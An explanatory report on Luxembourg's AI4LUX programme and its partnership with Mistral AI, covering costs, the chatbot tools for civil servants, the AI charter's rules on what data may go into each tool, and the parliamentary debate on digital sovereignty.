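# AI4LUX: Luxembourg's state AI programme with Mistral AI

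## What Luxembourg launched in March 2026

AI4LUX is the Luxembourg government's national campaign to present its artificial intelligence projects, and it has its own website. Prime Minister Luc Frieden launched it on 4 March 2026 at a joint press conference with Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI. Several of the projects use technology from Mistral, which is based in Paris. The first product is a chatbot for civil servants, which the State runs in its own data centres. Chatbots for citizens are due to follow.

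Frieden presented AI that day as a tool for citizens, competitiveness and the country's sovereignty (Chronicle.lu, 2026). In its official launch statement, *Kickoff of the national campaign on artificial intelligence*, the Luxembourg government promised all civil servants a "sovereign chatbot" in the coming weeks. They could use it with sensitive information and build "personalized intelligent agents" in it for some of their daily tasks. The government also promised citizens and businesses a legal chatbot on Legilux, the State's official website for Luxembourg law, and a chatbot on the most visited government websites to help people find what they need. It gave no date for either.

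The Ministry for Digitalisation, under Stéphanie Obertin, leads the modernisation of the State's digital services. The CTIE, the State's information technology centre, hosts and runs the new tools. In *Question parlementaire n° 2843* (2025), the ministry told parliament that the CTIE already operated Gov Cloud, a locally hosted platform built partly on open-source software.

Mensch founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix on 28 April 2023, after work at large American firms had convinced them that an oligopoly was forming. He gave this account under oath on 12 May 2026 to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Mistral then had 1,000 employees and a valuation of 12 billion euros, and was aiming for 1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. Mensch estimated, from memory, that public purchasers accounted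 for about 20% of its software revenue.

### The technology in plain words

A chatbot like this one runs on a large language model. To build the model, developers split a vast collection of text into tokens, such as a few letters of a word or a digit, and have a program repeatedly predict the next token. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to improve the predictions slightly. Further training makes the model answer requests instead of merely continuing text. In the early years, this further training relied heavily on people who marked which answers they preferred, as Mensch explained to the inquiry.

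The finished model treats a user's question as text to continue. It computes a likely next token, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. This process doesn't check the answer against a record of facts, so it can produce a fluent but false answer, which engineers call a hallucination.

The chatbot is the window where users converse with the model. Mistral's is called Le Chat, and the State runs its own copy for civil servants. An agent is a chatbot set up for a particular task, with standing instructions, a set of documents or access to other software. An official who answers the same kind of letter every week might give an agent the relevant rules and a few good past replies, and have it draft the next reply.

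Two other terms that matter for sovereignty, "open-weight" and "on-site hosting", are easily confused. An open-weight model has published parameters, so anyone can download it, alter it and run it without the maker's servers. Mistral's first model was open-weight. On-site hosting means that the customer runs the model on machines it controls, so its requests need not leave its own network. Neither implies the other, since a supplier can install a closed model in a customer's data centre under licence, and a customer can rent an open-weight model on somebody else's servers.

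Mistral charges differently depending on where its models run. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that customers using Mistral's servers pay by the token, with one model priced at 1 euro per million input tokens and 3 euros per million generated. Customers who host the software themselves pay for the processors and storage, and Mistral bills them for a licence and for adapting the tools. Luxembourg chose to host on site. That choice does not establish whether the models are open-weight, and the government did not name them in its announcements.

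### Campaign, partnership and strategy

Coverage of the launch tends to conflate a campaign, a contract and a policy document, though they date from different months and the sums of money attached to them differ by a factor of 75.

The national AI strategy came first. Three ministers presented it on 19 May 2025, together with strategies for data and quantum technologies, according to the Chamber of Deputies' *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 5 juin 2025* (2025), the minutes of a committee meeting at which deputies questioned the ministers. The strategy lists eleven flagship projects, each in a different field. They include a legal language model called 4LM for public administration, a chatbot to support school programmes, and an analysis of workers' skills for the labour market. Others deal with precision medicine, energy data, cybersecurity and the durability of space activities.

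Economy minister Lex Delles told the committee that the 3 billion euros often cited alongside Luxembourg's AI plans covers all three strategies over six years and includes private money. About 200 million is for two new computers, MeluXina-AI and MeluXina-Q, and 216 million is for digital work at the CTIE. Delles repeated the total in February 2026, when a deputy asked why an international index had ranked Luxembourg 57th for government strategy on AI. He replied in *Question parlementaire n°3516* (Delles, 2026) that the index probably did not yet reflect the new plans.

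The Mistral partnership followed on 17 June 2025. Frieden signed it with the ministers responsible for the economy, defence, digitalisation and research, and media, and announced it at Nexus, a technology conference in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) sets out the terms in general language. Mistral would open offices in Luxembourg and help create highly skilled jobs. The State would use Mistral's services over several years to build tools for the flagship projects, together with local companies. Public research institutes would work with Mistral on many subjects, above all "trusted and explainable AI for compliance", meaning systems whose output people can explain when they have to show they followed the rules.

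Two of the terms are firmer. All the solutions run on site, so that sensitive data stays under the State's exclusive control. The defence minister also signed a separate contract with Mistral, as part of the partnership, to bring AI tools into the work of the Luxembourg armed forces. The government did not publish the number of jobs, an opening date for the offices or a price.

AI4LUX is the youngest of the three and the least substantial. It consists of a slogan, an overview of the State's AI projects and the Luxembourg government's website *AI in service of People*, where a mascot called Lumi introduces the ministries' work. The launch statement contains no new law or budget. A ministry's project can appear under AI4LUX even if Mistral supplies nothing for it. The legal chatbot belongs to all three because the strategy includes 4LM among its flagships, the partnership provides the technology,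 and Frieden promised the resulting chatbot to the public at the launch.

### What the deal is worth

The usual figures for the programme's size come from All Eyes On Me's *AI4LUX* (2026), an article for employers and personnel managers. It puts the partnership at 40 million euros over five years and counts 12 projects under way. It also reports that 700 civil servants already had access to the technology at launch, and that the number could rise in stages to 50,000 licences. The article gives no source for these figures. The government gave no sum in its written announcements of the partnership and the launch, or in the ministers' answers to parliament of October 2025 and February 2026.

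If the 40 million figure is right, it covers the partnership, not AI4LUX as a whole. All Eyes On Me describes the money as being for deploying AI throughout the public administration, but does not break it down into licences, engineers' time and research. It is also unclear whether the sum includes the defence contract. Hardware may well cost extra, since Mensch has described customers paying for their own machines in on-site sales. The 216 million set aside for the CTIE could help pay for the hardware, though the ministers did not link the two.

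Forty million euros over five years is 8 million a year. If all of it went on licences and all 50,000 were in use from the start, each licence would cost 160 euros a year. But 50,000 is the maximum, and the programme began with 700 users.

For comparison, the Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution, has a framework agreement for Mistral's tools worth up to 140 million euros over at most four years, starting with 40,000 licences, according to ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026). Over four years, that comes to 875 euros per licence per year. This is also a maximum, and it presumably includes the work of Sopra Steria and Computacenter, the two IT service companies whose consortium won the contract. The comparison is too loose to show that Luxembourg got a low price, but it suggests that 40 million euros would not cover 50,000 heavily supported users.

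The campaign lists 12 projects, but the strategy has 11 flagships, and Delles was still giving the number as 11 two weeks before the launch. The campaign's list may include something that the strategy does not.

### Was Luxembourg Mistral's first state client?

All Eyes On Me called Luxembourg the first country to have "a global cooperation agreement of this scale" with Mistral. This refers to the agreement's breadth and size, but it can easily be shortened to the claim that Luxembourg was Mistral's first state client. Mistral does not make that claim in its short description of the deal, *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026), and neither did the government when it announced the partnership.

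The French contracts with firm dates are later than Luxembourg's. On 13 November 2025 the French economy ministry signed an agreement with DINUM, the French State's digital directorate, to take part in a trial of Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) describes a small trial, with the ministry's contribution capped at 129,849.19 euros. Its purpose was to learn what officials needed before the State decided what to buy from mid-2026. The models ran outside the ministry's own machines, on dedicated servers in partnership with Outscale, a French cloud company.

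The French armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement on 16 December 2025, according to *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra describes the agreement as a move from informal collaboration to procurement.

A third French case is harder to date. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) reports that the minister Laurent Marcangeli announced a partnership to "equip 10,000 civil servants", with the eventual aim of offering Le Chat to all 5.7 million public servants in France. The page is dated 24 April 2026 but does not include the date of the announcement. Marcangeli was in office from December 2024 to October 2025, so he may have made the announcement before Luxembourg signed anything. If he did, Luxembourg was not the first government to announce a deal with Mistral for its civil servants.

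The best evidence that Luxembourg is deploying Mistral's tools, and has not only announced them, is Mensch's own testimony to the Assemblée nationale. He said that Mistral had significant framework contracts with Luxembourg and was deploying its tools in the central administration there. He said it was doing nothing of the kind on that scale in France, where its public business lay mostly in the regions, with the Caisse des Dépôts, and in defence. Mensch had a commercial interest in shaming French deputies into buying more, and Paperjam reported the remark in Luxembourg under a flattering headline, *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. But he was under oath, and the deputies could have checked what he said about France with their own ministries.

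The claim holds in a narrow sense. Luxembourg seems to have been the first country to sign a single agreement with Mistral covering the central administration, research and defence, and by May 2026 it was ahead of France in putting the tools into ministries. The evidence does not support calling it the first state to work with Mistral or to promise Le Chat to its officials. French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu has since pledged one sovereign chatbot for about a million state employees, according to *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (Stanciuc, June 2026).

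### Timeline to December 2026

- 19 May 2025: three ministers present the national strategies for AI, data and quantum technologies.
- 17 June 2025: Frieden and fellow ministers sign the partnership with Mistral, and the defence minister's separate contract forms part of it.
- 13 October 2025: Obertin signs the answer in which the Ministry for Digitalisation tells parliament that the government has decided to use Mistral as a European supplier.
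- 4 March 2026: Frieden and Mensch launch AI4LUX and promise the chatbot to all civil servants within weeks.
- 25 June 2026: the ministry and the CTIE hold their eGovDay, where they also present letzdata.lu, a gateway to public-sector data for researchers and others, as Tageblatt's *eGovDay* (2026) describes. A day later RTL Lëtzebuerg's *eGovDay* (2026) reports that the AI tools are now available to state staff after a test phase. "Within weeks" had become nearly four months.
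- 8 September 2026: Luxembourg becomes an investor in its own supplier, with 10 million euros in Mistral's record funding round, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026).
- 7 December 2026: Obertin convenes the high committee on digital transformation, which brings together government, employers, unions, researchers and civil society. On the agenda, Le Quotidien's *L'État se dote d'une charte IA* (2026) reports, are a charter on AI for staff of the central administration and a register, now online, of the administrations' uses of AI. RTL Lëtzebuerg had already described rules from an AI charter in June, so the register is the newer of the two.

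## The tools civil servants use and the data they may enter

Luxembourg's civil servants have four AI tools that run in the CTIE's data centres: Le Chat for general office work, Mistral Code for programming, agents for SharePoint, and a service called "agent as a service". They may also use Microsoft's assistant Copilot, which runs in a public cloud, meaning on a company's servers that many customers share. The Ministère de la Digitalisation's AI charter, *Lignes directrices pour l’utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle dans l’Administration centrale*, lists each tool with where it runs and the data that staff may enter.

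### What each tool does

Le Chat is the first tool most officials will use. On the campaign's website, *Everyday administrative tasks, powered by AI* describes two groups of uses for it. Officials can ask for help with their own work, such as research for a file or a note, or a translation for an exchange with another country, and they can hand over routine jobs such as checking lists, sorting mail and classifying documents. For now they have to give the chatbot the material themselves, because it won't be linked to the administrations' own software until a later phase. To sort mail, for example, an official might paste in thirty messages and ask for a list by subject and urgency.

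Mistral Code is an assistant that completes, explains and rewrites code while programmers work. Merkur's *Proximus NXT and Mistral AI* (2025) lists it with Le Chat among the products that Proximus NXT, an IT company, offers from its own servers to organisations in the Benelux countries and beyond. The Luxembourg State runs its copy itself. The charter names no uses for it, but the CTIE has an obvious use for it in its many software projects. The centre had about 650 staff by its fiftieth anniversary in 2024 and is now working on around 350 projects, with another 90 in the queue, according to Luxtoday's *The digitalisation of Luxembourg’s public sector is gathering pace* (2026). Keeping the assistant in-house makes sense for security, since the source code of a population register would help anyone trying to break into it.

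SharePoint is Microsoft software for storing documents and building internal websites. The charter mentions agents for GovSpaces and the intranet, two places where the State uses SharePoint, but doesn't explain what the agents do. Agents of this kind normally use retrieval, in which software searches the site's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. An official could ask how to claim travel costs and get an answer based on the ministry's own circular. If the site still holds an outdated circular alongside the current one, the answer may come from the outdated version.

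The charter doesn't define "agent as a service" either, but the Ministry for Digitalisation's *Digital Government Strategy 2026-2030* explains what "as a service" means at the CTIE. The centre runs, maintains and secures a standard platform. Each department gets its own installation, which it can use more or less as delivered or adapt to its needs. An "agent as a service" is therefore probably an agent that a ministry orders for a whole team and the CTIE keeps running. It would differ from the personal agents that the government promised at the launch, which officials put together for themselves in the chatbot.

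### From the screen to the model and back

Suppose an official receives a letter in Polish from a ministry in Warsaw and wants to read it in French. The CTIE has only outlined how the system handles such a request, so the intermediate steps here are based on the usual design of an on-site chatbot.

1. The official signs in to Le Chat, attaches the letter and asks for a translation. The browser sends the file and the request over the State's network to a server at the CTIE.
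2. The chat software on that server extracts the text of the letter. It adds the official's request, any earlier messages in the conversation and some standing instructions that the official doesn't see. If the official has opened an agent, the software also adds the agent's instructions and the passages that retrieval has found.
3. The software passes all this text to the model, which runs on machines with specialised processors and generates the translation token by token.
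4. The server sends the tokens back as they arrive, so the French text appears on the screen bit by bit. The server stores the conversation, and the official can return to it later.

According to AI4LUX, the whole process stays inside the State's infrastructure. Patrick Houtsch, the CTIE's director, gave this as one of the reasons for running the AI in-house. He told RTL Lëtzebuerg that the data doesn't leave the State, and that his staff can be sure where it is and what happens to it.

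Translating the letter doesn't change the model's parameters, so the text can't turn up in a colleague's answer merely because the model has processed it. The text does remain in the stored conversation, and neither AI4LUX nor the charter specifies how long conversations are kept or which administrators can open them.

The model versions and the hardware are not public. The charter and AI4LUX name only products, and Mistral can run Le Chat on different models. Without the version, nobody outside the administration can look up how well the model does on published tests or how recent its training data is. The missing hardware details matter because the number of processors determines how many officials can get an answer at once and how large a model the CTIE can offer.

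### What changes with web search

A model can draw only on its training and the text it receives, so Le Chat can't take account of a regulation from last week unless someone pastes it in or switches on web search. With search on, Le Chat still runs at the CTIE but uses a function in the public cloud, according to the Ministère de la Digitalisation. The charter doesn't name the provider of that function or list what data leaves the CTIE.

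When a chat tool searches the web, the model usually turns the user's request into a few search terms, and the chat software sends them to an outside search service. The service returns a list of web pages with extracts. The software adds the extracts to the conversation, and the model, still running at the CTIE, generates an answer from them.

Even if an official's document never leaves the data centre, the search terms can reveal what is in it. For example, an official might paste in a letter from a restaurant owner in Echternach who can't pay her VAT and ask whether any relief is available. The model might then search for "VAT deferral insolvency restaurant Echternach". This leaves out her name, but Echternach is a small town, so the search could still identify her. The official didn't choose those words and may not see them before they are sent. It therefore makes sense that the charter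 bars all personal data from this mode instead of asking staff to judge each search.

Switching search on halfway through a conversation carries the same risk. The model still receives the earlier messages, so a letter included in the first message can influence a search in the tenth. The charter has no rule about this, but opening a new conversation before switching search on avoids this risk.

The restriction affects research most, the first use that AI4LUX lists, because research often needs current sources. Officials can still do this research by first searching with a general question, then copying the useful passages into a second conversation with search off and adding the details of the case there.

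### Which data may go where

The charter's table has six rows, here in translation.

| Service | Where it runs | "Permitted" data |
|---|---|---|
| Le Chat (without web search) | At the CTIE | Any type of data |
| Le Chat (with web search) | At the CTIE, with a function in the public cloud | No personal data, no sensitive data |
| Mistral Code | At the CTIE | Any type of data |
| AI agents for SharePoint (GovSpaces, intranet) | At the CTIE | Any type of data |
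| Agent as a service | At the CTIE | Any type of data |
| Copilot | Public cloud | No personal data, no sensitive data |

In every row, the data staff may enter depends on where the request goes. They may enter anything if the whole request stays at the CTIE, but no personal or sensitive data if any part of it goes to a public cloud. The rule does not depend on the supplier's nationality. Le Chat appears twice, once with personal and sensitive data allowed and once with them forbidden, although the official sees the same product both times and the difference may be a single setting.

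The word "permitted" is in quotation marks in the original, perhaps because hosting settles only one of the legal questions. The Ministère de la Digitalisation reminds staff a few lines earlier that they remain bound by professional secrecy and by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Pasting a citizen's medical file into Le Chat doesn't give an official the right to read it. Taken literally, "any type" would also cover classified documents, for which the charter has no separate rule.

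The permission in the Mistral Code row covers personal data as well as code. Programmers looking for a fault often need the record that caused it, which may be about a real person. They are allowed to give that record to the assistant because the assistant runs at the CTIE.

The table's two rows for agents don't cover who can see the answers. A team's agent may draw on documents that several people have added, and colleagues may be able to question it about all of them. Luxembourg restricts the movement of data between its own authorities as well as to outsiders. Luxtoday reports that government bodies may share a citizen's information with each other only within a specific procedure that the citizen has started. An agent shared by two ministries could break that rule even if all the data stayed within the CTIE.

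Copilot ties the State to an American supplier, but the charter's table classifies it by where requests are sent. Microsoft sells several products under the Copilot name, and the charter treats them all alike. The table bars personal and sensitive data from the public cloud, while the charter's text also bars confidential data, so an official who consults only the table could miss a restriction.

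For tools outside the table, such as ChatGPT, the charter's general rule is that staff should not share non-public professional information through applications that the administration hasn't deployed or made available. They should also avoid such applications on work devices and on private devices they use for work. For professional purposes, they should choose platforms from LogOn, the CTIE's catalogue.

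An early test of this rule came in June 2026, when parliament published a reply by the foreign minister, Xavier Bettel, to two opposition deputies who had asked about the "Luxemburgplan", a document from the government of the neighbouring German state of Saarland. Adami (2026), in *Wenn „ChatGPT“ parlamentarische Fragen beantwortet*, found that the reply's link to the plan was dead and that a tracking tag in the address showed the link came from ChatGPT. The ministry told the newspaper woxx that it had used AI, among other things, for its documentary research.

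The Luxemburgplan was already public, so nothing suggests that a secret leaked. Under the charter, the problems are the choice of tool and the unchecked link, which is a question of responsibility. The charter would have allowed the official to look for the same document using Le Chat with web search, although Adami points out that an ordinary web search also finds it. The reply came out more than two weeks before RTL Lëtzebuerg reported that the State's tools were available to staff, so the official who used ChatGPT may not have had Le Chat yet.

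### A tax letter, a draft bill and a statistic

An official in the tax administration might have a letter in which a citizen disputes her tax bill and explains that illness has cut her income, an unpublished draft bill on tax relief, and a table of average household incomes from the national statistics office's website.

An official may enter a letter containing a name, an income and a medical condition into Le Chat with web search off, and ask for a summary or a draft reply. The official may not enter it into Le Chat with search on, or into Copilot. Deleting the name wouldn't necessarily change that. Digitalisation minister Stéphanie Obertin explained in December 2026, when she presented a training game on data, that anonymity can fail once someone combines several pieces of data and puts them in context (Huberty (2026), in *Un escape game pour l’administration*). For example, an illness,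 an occupation and a village may be enough to identify someone.

The table also permits the official to give the letter to an agent at the CTIE. An agent that only the tax team uses for such disputes would be a reasonable choice, but the ministry's general intranet assistant would be a bad one because people not involved in the case might see the letter's contents.

The draft bill is the hardest of the three to place. It contains no personal data, and an official could argue that a technical change to a tax allowance isn't "sensitive" either, so Copilot would be allowed under the table. The charter's text rules that out if the draft is confidential, as a bill normally is before the government releases it. The official should therefore use only tools that run entirely at the CTIE for the bill. A search on how Belgium handles the same allowance is fine as long as it doesn't reveal what Luxembourg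 is planning.

The published statistic may go into any tool in the table, including Copilot and Le Chat with search on. The official should avoid entering it in ChatGPT for work, even though this would disclose nothing new, because ChatGPT isn't one of the administration's tools. An unpublished version of the statistic, with incomes for each village and profession, would need more care, because if a cell covers only two dentists, each could work out the other's income.

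The official will often want all three in one request, such as a reply to the citizen that takes account of the coming relief and compares her income with the average. The strictest rule then applies to the whole conversation, and search stays off.

### Building AI into administrative procedures

A chatbot does nothing until an official opens it and types. The State also wants AI to work inside the software that administrations already use for their files. AI4LUX calls this the next phase but gives no date.

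Houtsch explained the idea to RTL Lëtzebuerg with the example of a document that a citizen sends to the State by email or through MyGuichet, the online portal for official procedures. Today an official typically has to look at the document, categorise it and check that it is complete. Houtsch said AI can do these steps, but only if the CTIE builds it into the process.

If an application for housing aid arrives with three attachments, for example, the software could send them to the model without anyone having to copy or paste. The model would label them as a lease, an identity card and a bank statement. The software would then compare these labels with the procedure's list of required documents, find that a payslip is missing, and put the file in the right official's queue with a note. The official would decide whether to write to the applicant.

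Categorising documents and checking for completeness need different preparation. A general model can often recognise a lease without special training. To check completeness, the system needs an exact list of what each procedure requires, including exceptions such as self-employed applicants who have no payslip. The CTIE's portal supports more than 2,000 procedures, according to Luxtoday, and someone has to write down the requirements for each one the State wants to automate. The Ministry for Digitalisation acknowledges in its strategy that the administrations' internal processes vary widely and take a long time to digitalise. One of its first measures is to encourage public bodies to document them.

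The effects of a mistake would also depend on its type. If the model puts a file in the wrong category, the application may sit on the wrong desk for a week. If it overlooks the payslip, the citizen may get a letter asking for a document she has already sent. If it wrongly marks an application as complete, the mistake does less damage as long as an official reads the file before deciding. Under the charter, AI may not on its own take decisions that directly affect citizens.

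The strategy also requires critical services, the administrations' specialised applications and sensitive data to stay on the CTIE's infrastructure, even when a ministry develops its own software. A ministry that builds a tool to sort citizens' files therefore can't send those files to a model in a public cloud. This gives the CTIE control but adds work for a centre that already has 90 projects waiting.

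### Rollout, training and use

By late June 2026 the test phase was over, and in July Luxtoday reported that 14,000 civil servants had access to the chatbot, up from 700 at the launch. Although Le Chat is now generally available, it doesn't seem to have been set up automatically for every official. According to the State's training portal, course participants need a Le Chat account and can get more information from their ministry's "AI Champion", a local contact person.

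The portal offers two courses on Mistral's tools, both in English and free for public staff. The longer one, GovCampus' *AI basics & real-world use cases for MISTRAL AI*, takes seven hours. Participants learn to phrase requests, write emails and reports, summarise long texts and correct common errors in the output. They also learn to use AI within software such as Microsoft 365, which requires some care because the permission to enter any type of data covers the tools at the CTIE but not Microsoft's cloud.

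GovCampus' four-hour course, *Introduction to Mistral AI*, is closer to the charter's concerns. It covers open-weight models and how the choice of hosting affects where data goes. Participants practise with Le Chat and compare Mistral with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By the end they should be able to name at least two situations where Mistral would be preferable to a tool hosted by a single vendor. According to its description, the course offers "a balanced view", but the description includes no equivalent exercise on cases where a competitor would be better.

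Obertin's training game is about handling data in general. Four players have 90 minutes to save Luxembourg's historical records from a space station in the year 2137, and a trainer then shows them how they handled the data. Huberty reports that the lessons are practical, such as always entering telephone numbers in the same format. The game is in the catalogue of INAP, the State's training institute for public servants. With four players per session, training all 14,000 chatbot users would take 3,500 sessions.

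The 14,000 figure is the number of people with access to Le Chat, whether or not they use it. Public sources don't show how many of them use it, how often, or for which tasks, and there are no separate figures for Mistral Code or the agents.

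## The case for the programme and the objections to it

Luxembourg's ministers defend AI4LUX as a way to modernise the State without giving outsiders its data, and Mistral presents it as a purchase that other European states should copy. The deputies who questioned ministers about AI and digital sovereignty in 2025 and 2026 asked less about the chatbot than about related issues, such as American cloud services and talks with staff representatives.

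### The government's case

Frieden made the economic argument when he signed the partnership in June 2025, in remarks published with the government's announcement. He wanted Luxembourg to lead the world in the "sovereign data economy", and he thought that getting citizens, businesses and the administration to adopt new tools would matter more than developing them. Emphasising adoption is sensible for a country that is unlikely ever to train a leading model by itself.

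The policy makes most sense if officials will use AI whether or not the State provides it, a premise missing from the ministers' statements at the launch and the eGovDay. The foreign ministry's reply to parliament, which included a link from ChatGPT, suggests that they will. If the State only forbids outside tools, some officials will obey and lose the benefit of AI, while others will use ChatGPT on their phones, where the CTIE can't protect anything. Supplying a tool gives officials less reason to break the rule, but those who find Le Chat's answers worse than ChatGPT's will be as tempted as before.

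Obertin told RTL Lëtzebuerg in June 2026 that AI was a fixed part of modernising the State, and that its purpose was to relieve officials of repetitive tasks, not to replace them. Houtsch's case for hosting it in the State's own data centres supports her argument, because otherwise officials could use AI only for work that involves no personal or sensitive data. That would exclude much of the routine work in a tax office or a social security fund.

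Citizens are supposed to gain in two ways. Officials who spend less time sorting and translating can answer them sooner, and the planned chatbots will let them find simple information without asking an official. But saving officials time doesn't automatically get citizens a faster answer. If an official drafts a letter in half an hour instead of an hour, but the file then waits two weeks for a signature, the citizen won't notice the difference. This is why Houtsch wants to build AI into the procedures themselves.

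At the launch in March 2026, the Luxembourg government also argued that AI would change society faster and faster, so the country should be an "engaged actor" in the change and not a spectator. In the same statement, it acknowledged a need for "collective vigilance" and promised to work with all stakeholders, and deputies soon asked whether ministers had done so.

### Mensch's case for buying European

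Mensch made a broader case to the Assemblée nationale in May 2026, when he told deputies to think of sovereignty as leverage rather than isolation. He argued that Europe has nothing to bargain with if it imports all its digital services from the United States, but would have some leverage if it made some of them itself and exported a few.

Mistral already spends the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI. He expected all of Europe to do the same within three or four years, and put the amount at about a trillion euros. (He said "trilliard", which the English version of Paperjam's report translated as "sextillion".) If Europe buys this AI abroad, he argued, the money will widen its trade deficit and pay for research elsewhere, and a foreign supplier could cut off access. Selling electricity to American data centres would make up for little of this, since power is only about 10% of the cost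 of generating a token.

Mensch's remedy was for governments to concentrate their purchasing on AI, where margins are high. He said public demand amounts to nearly half of Europe's GDP. Suppliers could then grow from AI into less profitable services such as hosting. The United States had used public orders in this way since the 1940s. Mensch saw little use in spreading subsidies around. He also saw little use in regulation meant to shield European companies, because only large firms can easily absorb the cost of complying.

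His figures are imprecise. Government spending may be about half of GDP, but much of it goes on pensions, benefits and salaries, which no minister can redirect to software. Later in the hearing he multiplied 10,000 euros of AI a year by 400 million people and got 8 trillion euros instead of 4 trillion. The 400 million is also far more than Europe's workforce. His argument could still hold without these figures if AI becomes a large regular expense and buyers who wait find few suppliers left.

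Mensch has an obvious commercial interest here beyond selling more licences. He said that Mistral wants to reach a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2029, and that a gigawatt costs 50 billion dollars over five years. That sum was roughly four times what the company was worth at the time. To borrow on that scale, Mistral has to show lenders that customers will keep buying for years, and Mensch complained to the deputies that he lacked this certainty. But he added that Mistral wasn't trying to raise the public sector's share of its revenue by much.

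He gave Luxembourg as his example, saying it was ahead of France in deployment. He then urged central administrations to treat AI as a source of the productivity they would need because of Europe's demographics.

At the reported price of about 8 million euros a year, Luxembourg provides less than 1% of the revenue that Mistral was aiming for in 2026, which is too little to build a European supplier. The country is probably worth more to Mistral as a reference for other governments. Mensch also told the deputies to look at where a supplier reinvests its revenue, and Mistral trains its new models in France. French deputies can count that as a gain for their country, but Luxembourg's deputies have to rely on the promised offices, jobs and joint research.

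Luxembourg is also not buying the kind of AI use that Mensch described. His figure of 10,000 euros a year per person is for agents that work all day. The 8 million euros comes to about 570 euros for each of the 14,000 officials who had access to Le Chat in July. He reported that Mistral had doubled its own productivity in six months, but such results don't show what a ministry will gain from a chatbot. When Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked for economy-wide studies of the gains, he could offer only his clients' reports and his own firm's experience.

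Chatelain also asked what would happen if companies reorganised their work around cheap AI and the suppliers then raised their prices. Mensch didn't dispute the risk. He said suppliers invest money at the start because they know they can raise prices and margins once they have captured the market. He was worried about American oligopolies and saw this as a reason to build European competitors quickly. But a Luxembourg ministry that had built its procedures around Mistral's agents would face the same problem when its contract came up for renewal.

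Luxembourg's own 10 million euro investment in Mistral, reported by Tageblatt in September, would have bought less than 0.1 per cent of the company at May's valuation. That is too little to influence Mistral, but it gives Luxembourg a small financial interest in its supplier's success.

### A sovereign chatbot among American clouds

Sven Clement and Marc Goergen, who were elected for the Pirate Party, questioned the government's consistency. In question 3949 of 20 April 2026 (Chambre des Députés, 2026), they noted that the European Commission had just awarded European providers a framework contract for sovereign cloud services worth up to 180 million euros. Luxembourg's government, meanwhile, continued to support large American cloud sites in the country. Although the question doesn't mention Mistral or AI4LUX, it concerns the meaning of "sovereign", on which the government's case for the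 chatbot depends.

Their main worry was the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand data from American providers even when the servers are abroad. They also raised Section 702 of FISA, which covers surveillance of foreigners outside the United States, and American sanctions. They asked whether the government had carried out a formal risk analysis before it backed these sites, whether any binding rule reserved certain kinds of public data for European clouds, and whether there was a plan in case an American authority forced access to Luxembourg's data.

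In question 4173 of 2 June (Chambre des Députés, 2026), Clement explained why he wasn't satisfied with the reply. By his account, the government didn't give a yes or no answer about a risk analysis, and it justified its support for the American sites with market demand, AI capabilities and computing power. It conceded that the CTIE uses services such as Teams and Webex, two American tools for online meetings, but maintained that no "critical data" was stored with the suppliers concerned. Clement added that the reply dealt almost entirely with the CTIE and central government, although he and Goergen had also asked about municipalities, health, energy and finance.

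Clement has a good point in asking what the American sites add to sovereignty. American companies' services are available throughout Europe anyway, and a building in Luxembourg doesn't take those companies out of reach of American law. A local site may bring investment and computing power, but those are economic benefits rather than gains in sovereignty.

The deputies Ben Polidori and Franz Fayot had asked ministers similar questions in September 2025. When asked what protected personal data from foreign orders, the ministers cited the GDPR, under which a foreign court's or authority's demand for data has force only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The deputies also asked whether a contract clause barring the supplier from the data would hold up against an American order. The Luxembourg government's *Réponse à la question parlementaire n° 2843*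 (2025) refers to coexisting legal systems and a "balanced" approach but does not answer yes or no. An American company ordered to hand over data that the GDPR forbids it to disclose would have to break one of the two laws.

Obertin and the media minister said they had heard of no American demands for personal data that suppliers held for Luxembourg's public institutions. This is weak reassurance, because American orders can forbid a supplier from telling its customer about them. The ministers also said that the CTIE can identify the cloud services used in what it provides, but not those used by public bodies with another IT provider. Nearly eight months later, Clement pressed them on this gap in the CTIE's knowledge.

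According to the same reply, the government had decided to use European providers such as Mistral or Clarence, a Luxembourg company that offers a "disconnected" cloud, which is built on Google technology but runs without a link to Google's own network. The government therefore accepts American technology in a sovereign service, provided that the State or a local company keeps control of the data.

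Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, wanted a stricter definition when she appeared with Mensch in Paris. In her view, having a legal entity "vaguely established" in a country wasn't enough. Foreign entities must not control the company, and the data must never fall under American jurisdiction. Such a definition would also exclude some of Mistral's competitors.

Le Chat is the government's best answer to Clement, because the supplier is French and the data stays with the CTIE when web search is off. But it is only one of many tools officials use, and an official could summarise a confidential file in Le Chat and then discuss it on Teams. Clement's request for a written definition of "critical data" is therefore fair, especially since the AI charter's table uses the terms "personal" and "sensitive" instead.

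### How would anyone know whether it worked?

Polidori, Liz Braz and Francine Closener asked on 6 June 2025 how the government intended to measure digital sovereignty by 2030, and with which indicators. Margue, Obertin and Delles (2025) replied three weeks after the signing with Mistral. Their *Réponse commune à la question parlementaire N° 2423* defined digital sovereignty as a state's capacity for autonomous, secure and strategic control over its digital technologies. They wrote that it would take shape as the government carried out its three strategies and the flagship projects, but they gave no indicator. On this view, the government proves its sovereignty by finishing the projects it has chosen, and it's hard to see what could count as failure apart from delay.

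In January 2026, Clement cited the *Global AI Index*, which ranked Luxembourg 57th for government strategy. He asked whether the State lacked budgeted plans or had failed to report them to the index. Delles (2026) replied in *Réponse à la question parlementaire n°3516* that the index lagged behind the new strategy and that a small country can't score well on indicators that count absolute volumes. Even so, Luxembourg came 27th of 93 countries overall and 14th for talent. Delles also corrected two other rankings in Clement's question, both in Luxembourg's favour.

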